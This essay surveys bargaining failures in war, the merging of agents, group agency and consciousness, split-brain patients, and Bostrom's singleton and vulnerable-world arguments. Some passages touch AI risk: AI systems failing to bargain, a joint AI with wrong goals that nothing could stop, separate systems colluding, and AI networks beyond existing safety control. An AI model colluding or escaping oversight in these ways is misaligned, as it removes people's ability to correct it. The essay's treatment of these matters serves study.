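Suppose that A still has a 60% chance of winning but does not know how much B minds fighting. If B's cost is 10, B will let A have up to 70, and if it is 30, B will let A have up to 90. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 30. If A demands 70, B will agree either way. If A demands 90, B will agree 60% of the time, and the rest of the time they will fight, which is worth 50 to A. Demanding 90 therefore gets A an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, which is more than 70, so A demands 90 and accepts a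 40% risk of a fight. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is only 10, because it would announce the same thing if its cost were 30.

B may convince A by doing something a more reluctant opponent would not dare do, such as mobilising troops, but this can itself start a war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster anyway, so the warning had little effect.

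Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence, and might have won concessions by sharing what it knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not reveal its plan of attack without undermining it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that private information is a poor explanation for long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, but after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength quite well. Better information can even lead to war. In 1939 British leaders became more willing to fight Hitler as they became surer of what he wanted.

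### Promises that nobody can rely on

Powell puts more weight on commitment problems, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can happen even if neither side has secrets.

Suppose a piece of land yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner gets all the remaining harvests. A has a 20% chance of winning a war this year but a 90% chance next year. If B attacks now, B can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and A can expect 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would do better if A let B have all 100 this year and 60 next year, which would leave 40 for A. But next year A could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so A would no longer accept 40. B cannot count on more than 20 next year, or 120 in total, so B attacks now.

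Fearon points out that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

Powell found that, in this case and several others, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than a fight would waste. In the example, A's amount grows by 50, from 30 to 80, and a war now would waste 20. If A's power grew slowly enough, the two could adjust their deal a little each year. AI may make sudden shifts more common, if one new model can give a state or a company a large advantage within months.

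A first-strike advantage causes a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that in the original example A wins 75% of the time if A strikes first, but only 45% of the time if B does. To keep the peace, A now needs at least 65 and B at least 45, a total of 110, which is more than the 100 available. A split that gives A 60 would still be better for both than an open fight, but no split removes the temptation to strike first for both sides. Repeated dealings do not help here, because the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate.

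### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain. Fearon accepts that indivisible prizes could in principle lead rational states to war, but doubts that they often do, because the sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts.

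Powell argues that such cases are really commitment problems. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the whole prize is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than a fight. But whoever loses the draw has a reason to break the deal. If B loses, for example, it gets nothing, and it could still expect 30 from fighting.

### How many agents are worth having?

This example uses invented numbers to combine the costs of coordination and conflict. Solving a problem is worth 100, and each agent independently has a 30% chance of solving it. All n agents fail with probability 0.7ⁿ, so a group of n yields 100(1 − 0.7ⁿ) on average before costs. Coordination costs 1 for each pair of agents. In the last column, each pair also has a 2% chance of a conflict that costs the group 100, which adds an average cost of 2 per pair.

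| Agents | Yield | After coordination costs | After coordination and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| 2 | 51.00 | 50.00 | 48.00 |
| 3 | 65.70 | 62.70 | 56.70 |
| 4 | 75.99 | 69.99 | **57.99** |
| 5 | 83.19 | 73.19 | 53.19 |
| 6 | 88.24 | **73.24** | 43.24 |
| 7 | 91.76 | 70.76 | 28.76 |

With coordination costs alone, the best group size is 6, slightly better than 5. The sixth agent adds 5.04 to the yield and creates five new links, while the seventh adds only 3.53 and creates six. Adding the risk of conflict lowers the best size to 4.

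Even if messages were free, the best group size would still be 4 as long as the risk of conflict stayed the same. A hierarchy with n − 1 links would do best with 10 members if nobody fought, but with 4 if the boss could not keep the members from fighting.

The best group size depends on the assumed numbers, and would be 5 if a conflict cost 10 instead of 100. Copies of one model will often fail on the same problems, so extra copies will add less and the best group will usually be smaller. How often AI agents fight each other would have to be measured in experiments.

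### Contracts and open code

Many commitment problems disappear if someone can enforce contracts. In the game with the caps, a fine of more than 1 for keeping one's cap would make giving it away the better choice, whatever the other player does. A and B could settle this year who gets next year's harvest if a court could make A comply. Powell compares such agreements to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit but is worth little if the loser can ignore the decision. No court can force states to obey, which is one argument for a world government. AI agents that act for people or companies can use the ordinary courts, as long as the courts can still make somebody pay.

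Rivals without a court can partly make up for its absence by sharing their gains. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away part of its new strength, because its neighbours then have less reason to attack it. He sees the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too, as an example.

Contracts help less with private information. A court can enforce a split of 60 to 40, but it cannot show A how much B minds fighting. Mutual transparency might help, and computer programs can achieve it more easily than people because they can show each other their code. Suppose Bill and Rose each let a program decide about their caps, and each program gives the cap if the other program is identical and otherwise keeps it. Both programs give, and Bill and Rose get 2 each. If Rose switches to a program that always keeps the cap, Bill's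 program keeps his too, and Rose gets only 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the swap is now an equilibrium.

Real AI systems are much harder to read. A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from them what it will do in a new situation. Each side would also have to make sure that the system it inspected is the one the other side will use. Openness can also be dangerous if it exposes a plan or a weakness, as it would have done for Japan in 1904.

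### Merging two agents into one

A more radical remedy is to replace the two agents with one that acts for both. Someone then has to decide what the merged agent should want. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under two assumptions, the merged agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The first is that each person and the merged agent maximise expected utility, meaning that they give every outcome a number and choose the gamble with the highest average. The second is that the merged agent shares any preference or indifference that all the individuals have in common.

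If two outcomes are equally good for everyone, the merged agent must be indifferent between them, so only the individuals' utilities can matter to it. For each individual, the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of the outcomes' utilities, and the same must hold for the merged agent. Its utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, because multiplying them, squaring them or combining them in any other nonlinear way would break this rule. With equal weights, an agent acting for Bill and Rose would swap their caps, because swapping gives a total utility of 4 and the other outcomes give 3 or 2.

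The theorem leaves the weights open, so Bill and Rose would still have to bargain over them. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen recalls the well-known criticism that nobody can separate the weights from the utilities. Doubling all of Rose's utilities and halving her weight leaves the merged agent's choices unchanged, so an observer cannot tell whether the agent favours Rose or treats her as caring more about caps.

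Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to agree about probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed what changes when they disagree. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

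A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot offer them this. Whatever the cake's colour, it will give Bob everything if Alice's weight is below one third, cut the cake in half if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and give Alice everything if her weight is above two thirds. Critch proved that a merged agent on the Pareto frontier must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the agent observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights will be in the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice will get the whole cake. Over time, the agent will give more and more weight to whoever predicts better.

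Critch describes this as settling a bet. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the winner gets 30 and the loser gets nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet because each is confident of winning, and the same kind of mutual confidence can make A and B fight. The loser will also have a reason to reprogram the robot, so this kind of merger has its own commitment problem unless neither owner can undo it.

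Critch lists other difficulties. A robot that serves only Alice is on the Pareto frontier, so being on the frontier does not guarantee a deal that Bob would accept. People may misreport their beliefs, or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, to get more influence. The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A further complication is that people may differ in how much they care about the future. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), an agent that consistently combines the goals of such people needs rewards that depend on past events.

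### Compatible AI systems or one joint system

Very capable AI systems might not solve these problems by themselves. Jesse Clifton warned in a 2019 research agenda that bargaining failures between powerful AI systems could be catastrophic. Torges (2021) took the argument further in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to make powerful AI systems more cooperative. Torges argues that AI systems might fail to reach a deal even if they do exactly what their developers want. Similarly, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, although both would have considered it a disaster.

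One obstacle is that many deals are possible. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 beats fighting for both sides, but A would prefer 70 and B would prefer that A get 50. Suppose A's AI system has learned to share the gains from peace equally, which gives A 60, and B's system has learned to share the prize equally, which gives B 50. If both refuse to accept less, their demands total 110, more than the prize of 100, and they will fight even though neither has any secrets. Refusing can be reasonable, because a system that accepts anything better than a fight is easy to exploit. The systems could also begin with different assumptions about each other, so that one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff.

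More intelligence may not resolve this clash, because any method the two systems use to choose fairly between their rules will favour one of them, and they will then have to bargain about the method. Torges thinks such clashes are more likely if developers train their systems separately, because each system learns to cooperate with its training partners. Human upbringing may have a similar effect. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers from Western students were usually 42–48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

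Torges therefore wants the developers to settle the matter before their systems have to. Which arrangement would favour each developer is less clear now than it will be once their systems exist, so the developers have less to disagree about. They could build separate but compatible systems, for example by agreeing on how to train them or on a rule for dividing gains, or they could build one joint system that serves them all.

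Torges leans towards the joint system, because no AI systems would then have to bargain with each other, and the developers would find it harder to back out and would no longer be racing each other. But compatible systems are probably easier to arrange. An agreement on common standards largely enforces itself, because a developer who makes an incompatible system is also worse off, while a joint project needs common management. Torges knew of no case in which rivals had merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem, and they usually agree on standards instead.

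It is not clear that developers would manage either. If they are nearly level in a race, each may have to commit to a design before seeing what the other has chosen, and the designs may not fit. If one is far ahead, the others can adapt to it, but it may already be powerful enough to ignore them. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, is less pessimistic about developers in general and questions the common assumption that they cannot coordinate to limit the risks of AI.

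Torges also raises objections. Advanced AI systems might be reasonable enough to find a fair rule by discussing it, although developers cannot count on their training to produce such systems. A joint project could have bad side effects, such as speeding up AI development, which Torges leaves out of the comparison. The developers would also have to agree on the joint system's goals, which brings back the problems Harsanyi and Critch left open.

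Another objection is that if a joint system turns out to have the wrong goals, there may be no other system powerful enough to stop it. Two separate systems give some protection, though not much if they have the same flaw or collude. The case for a joint system is therefore strongest if developers can reliably make AI systems do what they want. It is more attractive to someone who mainly fears a war between obedient AI systems than to someone who mainly fears a disobedient one.

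## Philosophical arguments about single and plural minds

Harsanyi and Critch asked what a merged agent should want. Philosophers have asked whether courts, companies and countries are already agents of this kind, with beliefs and goals of their own. They have also asked whether each person is a single mind, and whether a world with fewer minds would be worse.

### Can a group be an agent?

According to *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015), an agent needs states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and the ability to act on them. A cat easily has all three, and a thermostat barely does. The shoppers in a supermarket do not have them as a group, because they are not organised together. A company may have them if its reports and budgets play the roles that beliefs and desires play in a person. Two people who carry a piano downstairs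 act together without creating a third agent, since their own intentions are enough to explain what they do.

List believes in group agents mainly because successful theories in economics treat companies as agents. A sceptic can answer that "the company wants to expand" is just shorthand for what its directors want. This answer is harder to defend when a group accepts something that most of its members reject.

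List (2002) describes such a case. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant took that action.

| | Did the defendant do it? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
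| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three judges each hold consistent views and accept the law that a defendant is liable if he did something his contract forbade. By majority vote, they can still find that the defendant did it, that the contract forbade it, and that he is not liable, which contradicts the law. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma.

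The same problem can arise outside courts. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, when propositions are logically connected in this way, no voting rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any combination of views that members might hold, provided each member's views are consistent. It must also always produce complete and consistent answers, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition in the same way, based only on the members' views on that proposition.

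A group could avoid contradictions by requiring a larger majority. With k propositions, any majority above (k − 1)/k is enough. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one of the accepted propositions, so at least one member accepts them all. Since that member is consistent, the accepted propositions are consistent too. The court has four propositions, counting the law itself, so more than three quarters of its judges would need to agree. With three judges, the vote would have to be unanimous, and this court would decide nothing about the defendant.

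List and Pettit prefer to drop the condition that the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the votes about that proposition. The court can vote on the two premises and let the verdict follow, which makes the defendant liable even though two of the three judges disagree. Or it can vote only on the verdict and clear the defendant, but then it cannot say which part of the case failed, because Judges 2 and 3 disagree about that. With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members believes, because if each of three members rejects a different premise, every premise still passes by two votes to one.

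The choice of procedure also affects accuracy. Suppose that the defendant really is liable, and that each of three judges independently has a 70% chance of being right about each premise. If the court votes on the premises, it gets both right, and finds the defendant liable, 61% of the time. Each judge gets both right only 49% of the time, so a vote on the verdict finds the defendant liable slightly less than half the time. With 101 judges, the court would almost always find the defendant liable by voting on the premises, but only 42% of the time by voting on the verdict. In other cases, voting on the verdict is more accurate. If the defendant did the act but the contract did not forbid it, three judges correctly clear the defendant 83% of the time by voting on the premises and 89% of the time by voting on the verdict.

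### Overruling the members

List and Pettit conclude that a group must sometimes overrule its members to stay coherent, and that a group which does this reliably is an agent in its own right, though they do not believe in a group spirit. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, they argue that the group's judgement on one proposition has to depend on its members' judgements across many propositions, not just that one. Two courts with identical judges can therefore give opposite verdicts if they use different procedures.

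Individualists reply that this is still a fact about the judges and their rules. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) calls List and Pettit's core argument invalid. It accepts that a group must often hold beliefs that few of its members hold, but denies that this makes facts about the group hard to reduce to facts about individuals. In the example, anyone who knows how the judges voted and which procedure they used can work out the verdict.

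Another objection is that members may not vote sincerely. If the court votes on the premises, Judge 2 can get the verdict they think is right by voting that the defendant didn't do it, despite believing otherwise. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and the court clears the defendant. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* argues that political scientists should keep analysing legislatures and parties as collections of individuals, since treating them as agents hides this kind of strategic voting and the power of whoever sets the agenda. Strategic voting can even make a group deny something that all its members believe. For example, party members who oppose a climate policy might vote against the statement that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because accepting it would help the other side.

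Strategic voting is a good reason not to treat every parliament as a mind, but it is a weaker objection when a group's members care about getting each question right. If the three judges vote honestly on the premises, the court will still find the defendant liable even though most of them would have ruled the other way. One can describe this as the court's decision or as the result of three votes and a rule, and both descriptions predict the same verdict.

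### Is one mind already a group?

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the mind as a large number of small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, the process in charge of building sets off others that choose a spot, add blocks and stop when the tower is high enough. Adding a block takes further processes for finding, grasping and placing it. Minsky also thought that these processes compete, and that a process loses influence to its rivals if its own parts stay in conflict for too long. For example, a child whose urges to build and to smash are deadlocked may stop playing and go to eat.

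In *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, Halpin (2025) argues that AI researchers have mistakenly located intelligence in the individual, an idea Halpin traces to the philosophers John Locke and Immanuel Kant. Halpin's counterexample is the large language model, a statistical model of what millions of people have written on the Web. Such a model may act as one agent, but it depends on those people's thinking.

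But a person's experience seems unified. Someone at a concert sees the violinist and hears the violin together. In 1890, the psychologist William James imagined twelve people who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. So a conscious mind has to be more than a collection of parts that each hold a piece. It may still have parts, if the connections between them can unify its experience.

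### Patients with a divided brain

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives what the eyes see on the right. The right half controls the left hand and receives what the eyes see on the left.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes how split-brain patients who see an object on their left may say they saw nothing, yet pick it out correctly with the left hand. When experimenters flashed the word "Texas" on the left side to a patient known as Joe, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he could not explain why. In another test, they showed Joe a number on the left, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he got it right. This looks like two minds playing a game, although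 Joe may simply have known the number and struggled to say it.

Other findings suggest that the patients still have one mind. They mostly behave normally and report feeling unchanged. Wherever a flash of light appears in their field of view, they can say where it was and point to it with either hand. One patient matched pictures better on the left and matched pictures to words better on the right, but it made no difference whether he answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. So perception seems largely divided, while control of the body is more unified.

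De Haan and colleagues say the evidence doesn't settle whether these patients have one mind or two. Two minds could be coordinating through the remaining nerve connections, or through small movements that one half makes and the other notices. Or the patients could have one mind with badly integrated experiences, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture. The answer may also lie somewhere between one and two.

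*Hemispheric disparity theory* presents the split-brain puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: each person has one mind, produced by one integrated brain; cutting the brain in two produces two separate experiences; and split-brain patients' experience is largely unified. It rejects the first claim and argues that even a healthy person's mental unity is only apparent.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi maintains that split-brain patients have two separate experiences. His integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates. According to *An information integration theory of consciousness*, cutting the connections between the hemispheres splits one highly integrated system into two smaller ones. A larger system that includes both still exists, but it integrates very little information. De Haan and colleagues point out that if these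 patients turned out to have a single consciousness, this would seriously challenge the theory.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a mind that divides for a while and then reunites. As *How to Analyze (Intentional) Consciousness in Terms of Meta-Belief and Temporal Awareness* retells it, a student has fifteen minutes left in a physics exam and two possible solutions to a problem. A device lets the student separate the two halves of the brain so each can work on one solution. During that time, there seem to be two streams of thought, neither aware of the other's work, though only one student is taking the exam. If this is possible, the number of minds depends on how the parts are connected at the time, and a person might sometimes benefit from having two.

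### Could a country be conscious?

A group can be an agent without feeling anything. List notes that the FBI is aware of a fact if the organisation can access, report and use the information. Whether the FBI has subjective experience, as a bat presumably does, is a separate question.

Most philosophers who believe in group agents think that groups are not conscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that materialists, who hold that consciousness comes from the way matter is organised, should take group consciousness seriously. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens could be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours. Schwitzgebel imagines one alien as a squid-like animal whose brain is spread over a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light and can swim away from the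 body without interrupting its thoughts. Another looks like a woolly mammoth, makes good conversation and enjoys Shakespeare, but has ten million insects in place of neurons. If both are conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals.

Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye, and much of what they see results from other people's actions. If only one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation counts as communication, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. The estimate is generous, since it counts seeing a wall that somebody painted years ago as communication. But Schwitzgebel does not need the numbers to match, because a mouse has fewer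 than 10⁸ neurons. The country also pursues goals, responds to threats, counts its own population and tells other countries what it intends to do. In Schwitzgebel's view, it does all this at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

One objection to group consciousness is that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts. Hilary Putnam assumed this without argument about creatures that feel pain, to rule out swarms of bees. Tononi holds that when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. Schwitzgebel finds both versions hard to believe. Putnam's implies that if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, you would lose consciousness while talking and acting exactly as before. Tononi's implies that if an election integrated enough information, a single extra ballot could make every voter unconscious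 without anyone noticing.

David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that a country's abilities may come mostly from its people's abilities and only slightly from how they interact. Likewise, a mammoth with two little people talking in its hump would not be conscious merely because they were clever. Schwitzgebel replied that three hundred million people exchange far more information than two, and that specialised systems inside a rabbit's brain also do much of its work. Andy Clark's view that consciousness needs very fast, synchronised communication would exclude countries too, but it would also exclude a huge alien whose thoughts took hours to cross its body. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) proposed another principle to exclude countries. Schwitzgebel answered in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*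 that this principle might fail to exclude some existing groups, makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and looks ad hoc.

List uses Tononi's theory to argue that groups probably lack experience, and that this supports treating them differently from individuals. Closing a company may hurt its workers, for example, but the company itself would have no feelings to consider. List admits that the theory is controversial. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that, even if the theory is correct, a group could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious.

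Schwitzgebel is not sure that the United States is conscious, and allows that his argument may only be a challenge to find a theory of consciousness that excludes it. At the least, the argument shows that intelligent behaviour is a poor guide to the number of conscious minds. If such behaviour is enough for consciousness, it is hard to exclude a country, and there is no agreement yet on what else might be needed.

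### Separate persons

The number of minds may also matter for ethics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls criticised utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare. A sensible person accepts an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's desires belonged to one person. But if Bill suffers the pain and Rose gets the benefit, Rose's benefit does not compensate Bill. Rawls therefore objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons.

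For example, a policy might make Bill worse off by 10 and Rose better off by 15. Harsanyi's merged agent, if it weighted them equally, would choose the policy, and would be right to if Bill and Rose were the same person. Rawls asked instead which principles people would accept if they did not know who they would turn out to be. He thought they would insist on equal basic liberties and allow inequalities only if these also benefited the worst off.

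Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the distinction between persons is less deep than it seems. In his view, a person consists only of a brain, a body and a series of connected experiences. Memories, intentions and traits of character connect a child to the old woman she becomes, but these connections weaken over the decades. Utilitarians can therefore give less weight to the boundaries between lives without imagining that humanity is one huge person. They can say instead that one life is more like the history of a nation, whose citizens change.

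This reply helps utilitarians less than it seems to. If the old woman is almost a different person from the child, then making the child suffer for her sake is almost like making Bill suffer for Rose. Parfit saw that his view might lead people to apply principles of fairness within a single life as well as between lives, though he also thought it gave them a reason to give those principles less weight. Rawls's complaint also still holds in a simpler form, because Bill doesn't feel Rose's relief, however loosely his own experiences are connected.

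### Friends, critics and copies

Some good things, such as friendship, require more than one person. A friend cares about you for your own sake and could have chosen not to. Someone who imagined both sides of a friendship might get the same pleasant feelings, but nobody else would care about them. If friendship were valuable only because it feels good, one very happy mind could replace a thousand friends. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt that only feelings matter. He imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked, and thought that most would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Presumably they also want real friends, not just the feeling of having them.

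People also need others in order to judge independently. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people have to hear objections from someone who believes them, not only from teachers who reject them. A single mind can rehearse an objection without appreciating how strong it is. Mill also thought that forming one's own opinions and way of life is part of living well, so if everyone took their views from one adviser, they would miss that part of a good life even if the advice were always right.

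Exact copies of a mind add little, because a copy of you would already know all your jokes and share your blind spots. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a similar point about variety in 1710, writing that filling a library with a thousand fine copies of Virgil would be a kind of poverty.

Unlike a book, which is valuable to its readers, a mind has experiences that matter to the mind itself. Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences. If identical experiences counted only once, and the universe were so large that every possible experience already occurred somewhere, torturing someone would add no suffering to the world.

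One can accept Bostrom's argument about suffering and still agree with Leibniz about variety. A thousand copies in pain would then be a thousand times as bad as one, while a thousand identical happy lives might be worth less than a thousand different ones. Such cases would be rare, because copies stop being identical as soon as different things happen to them.

### If many minds became one

Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that people are becoming nodes in planet-wide networks as they exchange information with AI services through phones, wearable computers or brain implants, and that these networks may develop goals of their own. Schneider thinks such a "global brain" already exists or will exist within several years, and is particularly worried that AI services from different companies might combine into systems that nobody designed and that existing safety methods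 cannot control.

People don't lose their individuality just by being part of a network, as telephone users show. Merging minds would require connections more like the corpus callosum, which would make one person's thoughts directly available to another. According to Tononi's theory, if two people gained more and more such connections, they would at some point suddenly become one conscious being. If consciousness can be partly unified, as some researchers suspect it is in split-brain patients, there might be no such point.

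Separate minds could gain much by merging. The merged mind would not need to summarise what one part knew for another, and its former members could no longer bluff or betray each other, though before merging they would still have to bargain over what the new mind should want. It could also understand first-hand what each of them had suffered. Rawls's complaint would no longer apply to its choices, because the same mind would bear the harm and receive the benefit. But separate people would still have to decide whether to merge, and if Bill refused, Rose's gain would not justify forcing him.

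Parfit considered what would happen to the characters of two people who merged. He imagined that he loved Wagner and always voted socialist, and that he merged with someone who hated Wagner and always voted conservative. The result, he joked, would be a tone-deaf floating voter. He thought some people would regard this as almost as bad as death, while others might welcome losing traits they disliked. In his view, whether we call this survival makes little difference, because what matters is how much of each person's character and memories continues.

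Even if everything in both characters survived, the people who merged could no longer be friends or disagree with each other as separate people. The merged mind could divide its attention, as Parfit's student did, but both parts would start from the same memories. If everyone merged, there would be only one set of moral views, and nobody could object if they were wrong. A merger might also be impossible to undo. The student's two halves share a past and reunite after a few minutes. If Bill and Rose separated after twenty years, each would have a claim to the same memories, and neither would be the person who had agreed to merge.

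## Arguments for one governing power and for many

People can keep their separate minds and still live under a single governing power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says a singleton has one agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The United Nations can do neither, so it is not a singleton.

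A singleton need not be a tyranny. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine that nobody can overrule, and even a moral code, if enough people follow it and enforce it on the rest. Below the top level, a singleton can contain as many people, companies and regions with their own aims as a liberal democracy does. A world federation might leave schools, courts and most taxes to its member states while an elected parliament controls the only army. Tyranny also doesn't require a singleton, since the world could be divided among two hundred independent dictatorships.

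### Problems that no single state can solve

Two states in an arms race may both wish they had spent their weapons money on hospitals, but neither can safely disarm first. A power above them can order both to disarm and can send inspectors to check that they do. Bostrom sees the ability to solve such global coordination problems as the one useful property that all singletons share.

He gives other examples. If many groups race to settle space, those that burn the most resources to travel fastest may get there first and leave little for anyone to enjoy. The first state to develop superintelligence might take most of the world's wealth, while a singleton formed beforehand could have shared it more evenly. Through evolution, the beings that multiply fastest could come to dominate, whether or not their lives are worth living. A singleton could change which traits help beings multiply.

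The singleton hypothesis is Bostrom's conjecture that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. But this growth could stop at two or three large blocs. Bostrom accepts that surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a central power, while cryptography might hinder it. Disasters may also encourage unification. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, although both fell far short of a world government.

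### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a more urgent reason for central power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. If one person in a million wanted to blow up a city, a world of eight billion would contain eight thousand such people, and the threat of punishment does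 not deter someone willing to die.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

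Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and only one of them depends on people who want destruction:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Nuclear weapons that cannot survive a first strike | A power that can restrain states |
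| Many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Much more severe global warming | Rules that every state enforces |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More careful study beforehand |

The second kind nearly existed during the Cold War. Missile submarines reassured both superpowers that they could retaliate after an attack, but if the submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had more reason to strike first. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligence could have the same structure, since the leading developer might have to either release a system before it is safe or lose to someone who takes greater risks.

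Making people nicer would not help much against the first kind. Suppose that 10,000 people would use a black ball if they could, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If making people nicer halved the group to 5,000, it would prevent disaster only if the number needed were above 5,000, a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom roughly estimates that the risk would fall by 5–10%.

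He therefore looks to policing and global governance. In his most extreme scheme, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software checks the recordings for signs of an attack, and officers step in if it finds any. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Every state would have to take part, because a single state that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy, could shelter the person who starts a pandemic. The system would also have to exist before the danger appeared, since a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction without warning.

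### How strong is the argument?

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also leaves open whether the benefits of its remedies would outweigh the risks. A dictator could use the surveillance system, and a world government would be a single point of failure. He suggests building the surveillance system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, but doesn't know how well this would work in practice.

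The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. The nuclear record gives some support to each side. States failed to disarm despite decades of fear, and had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have any.

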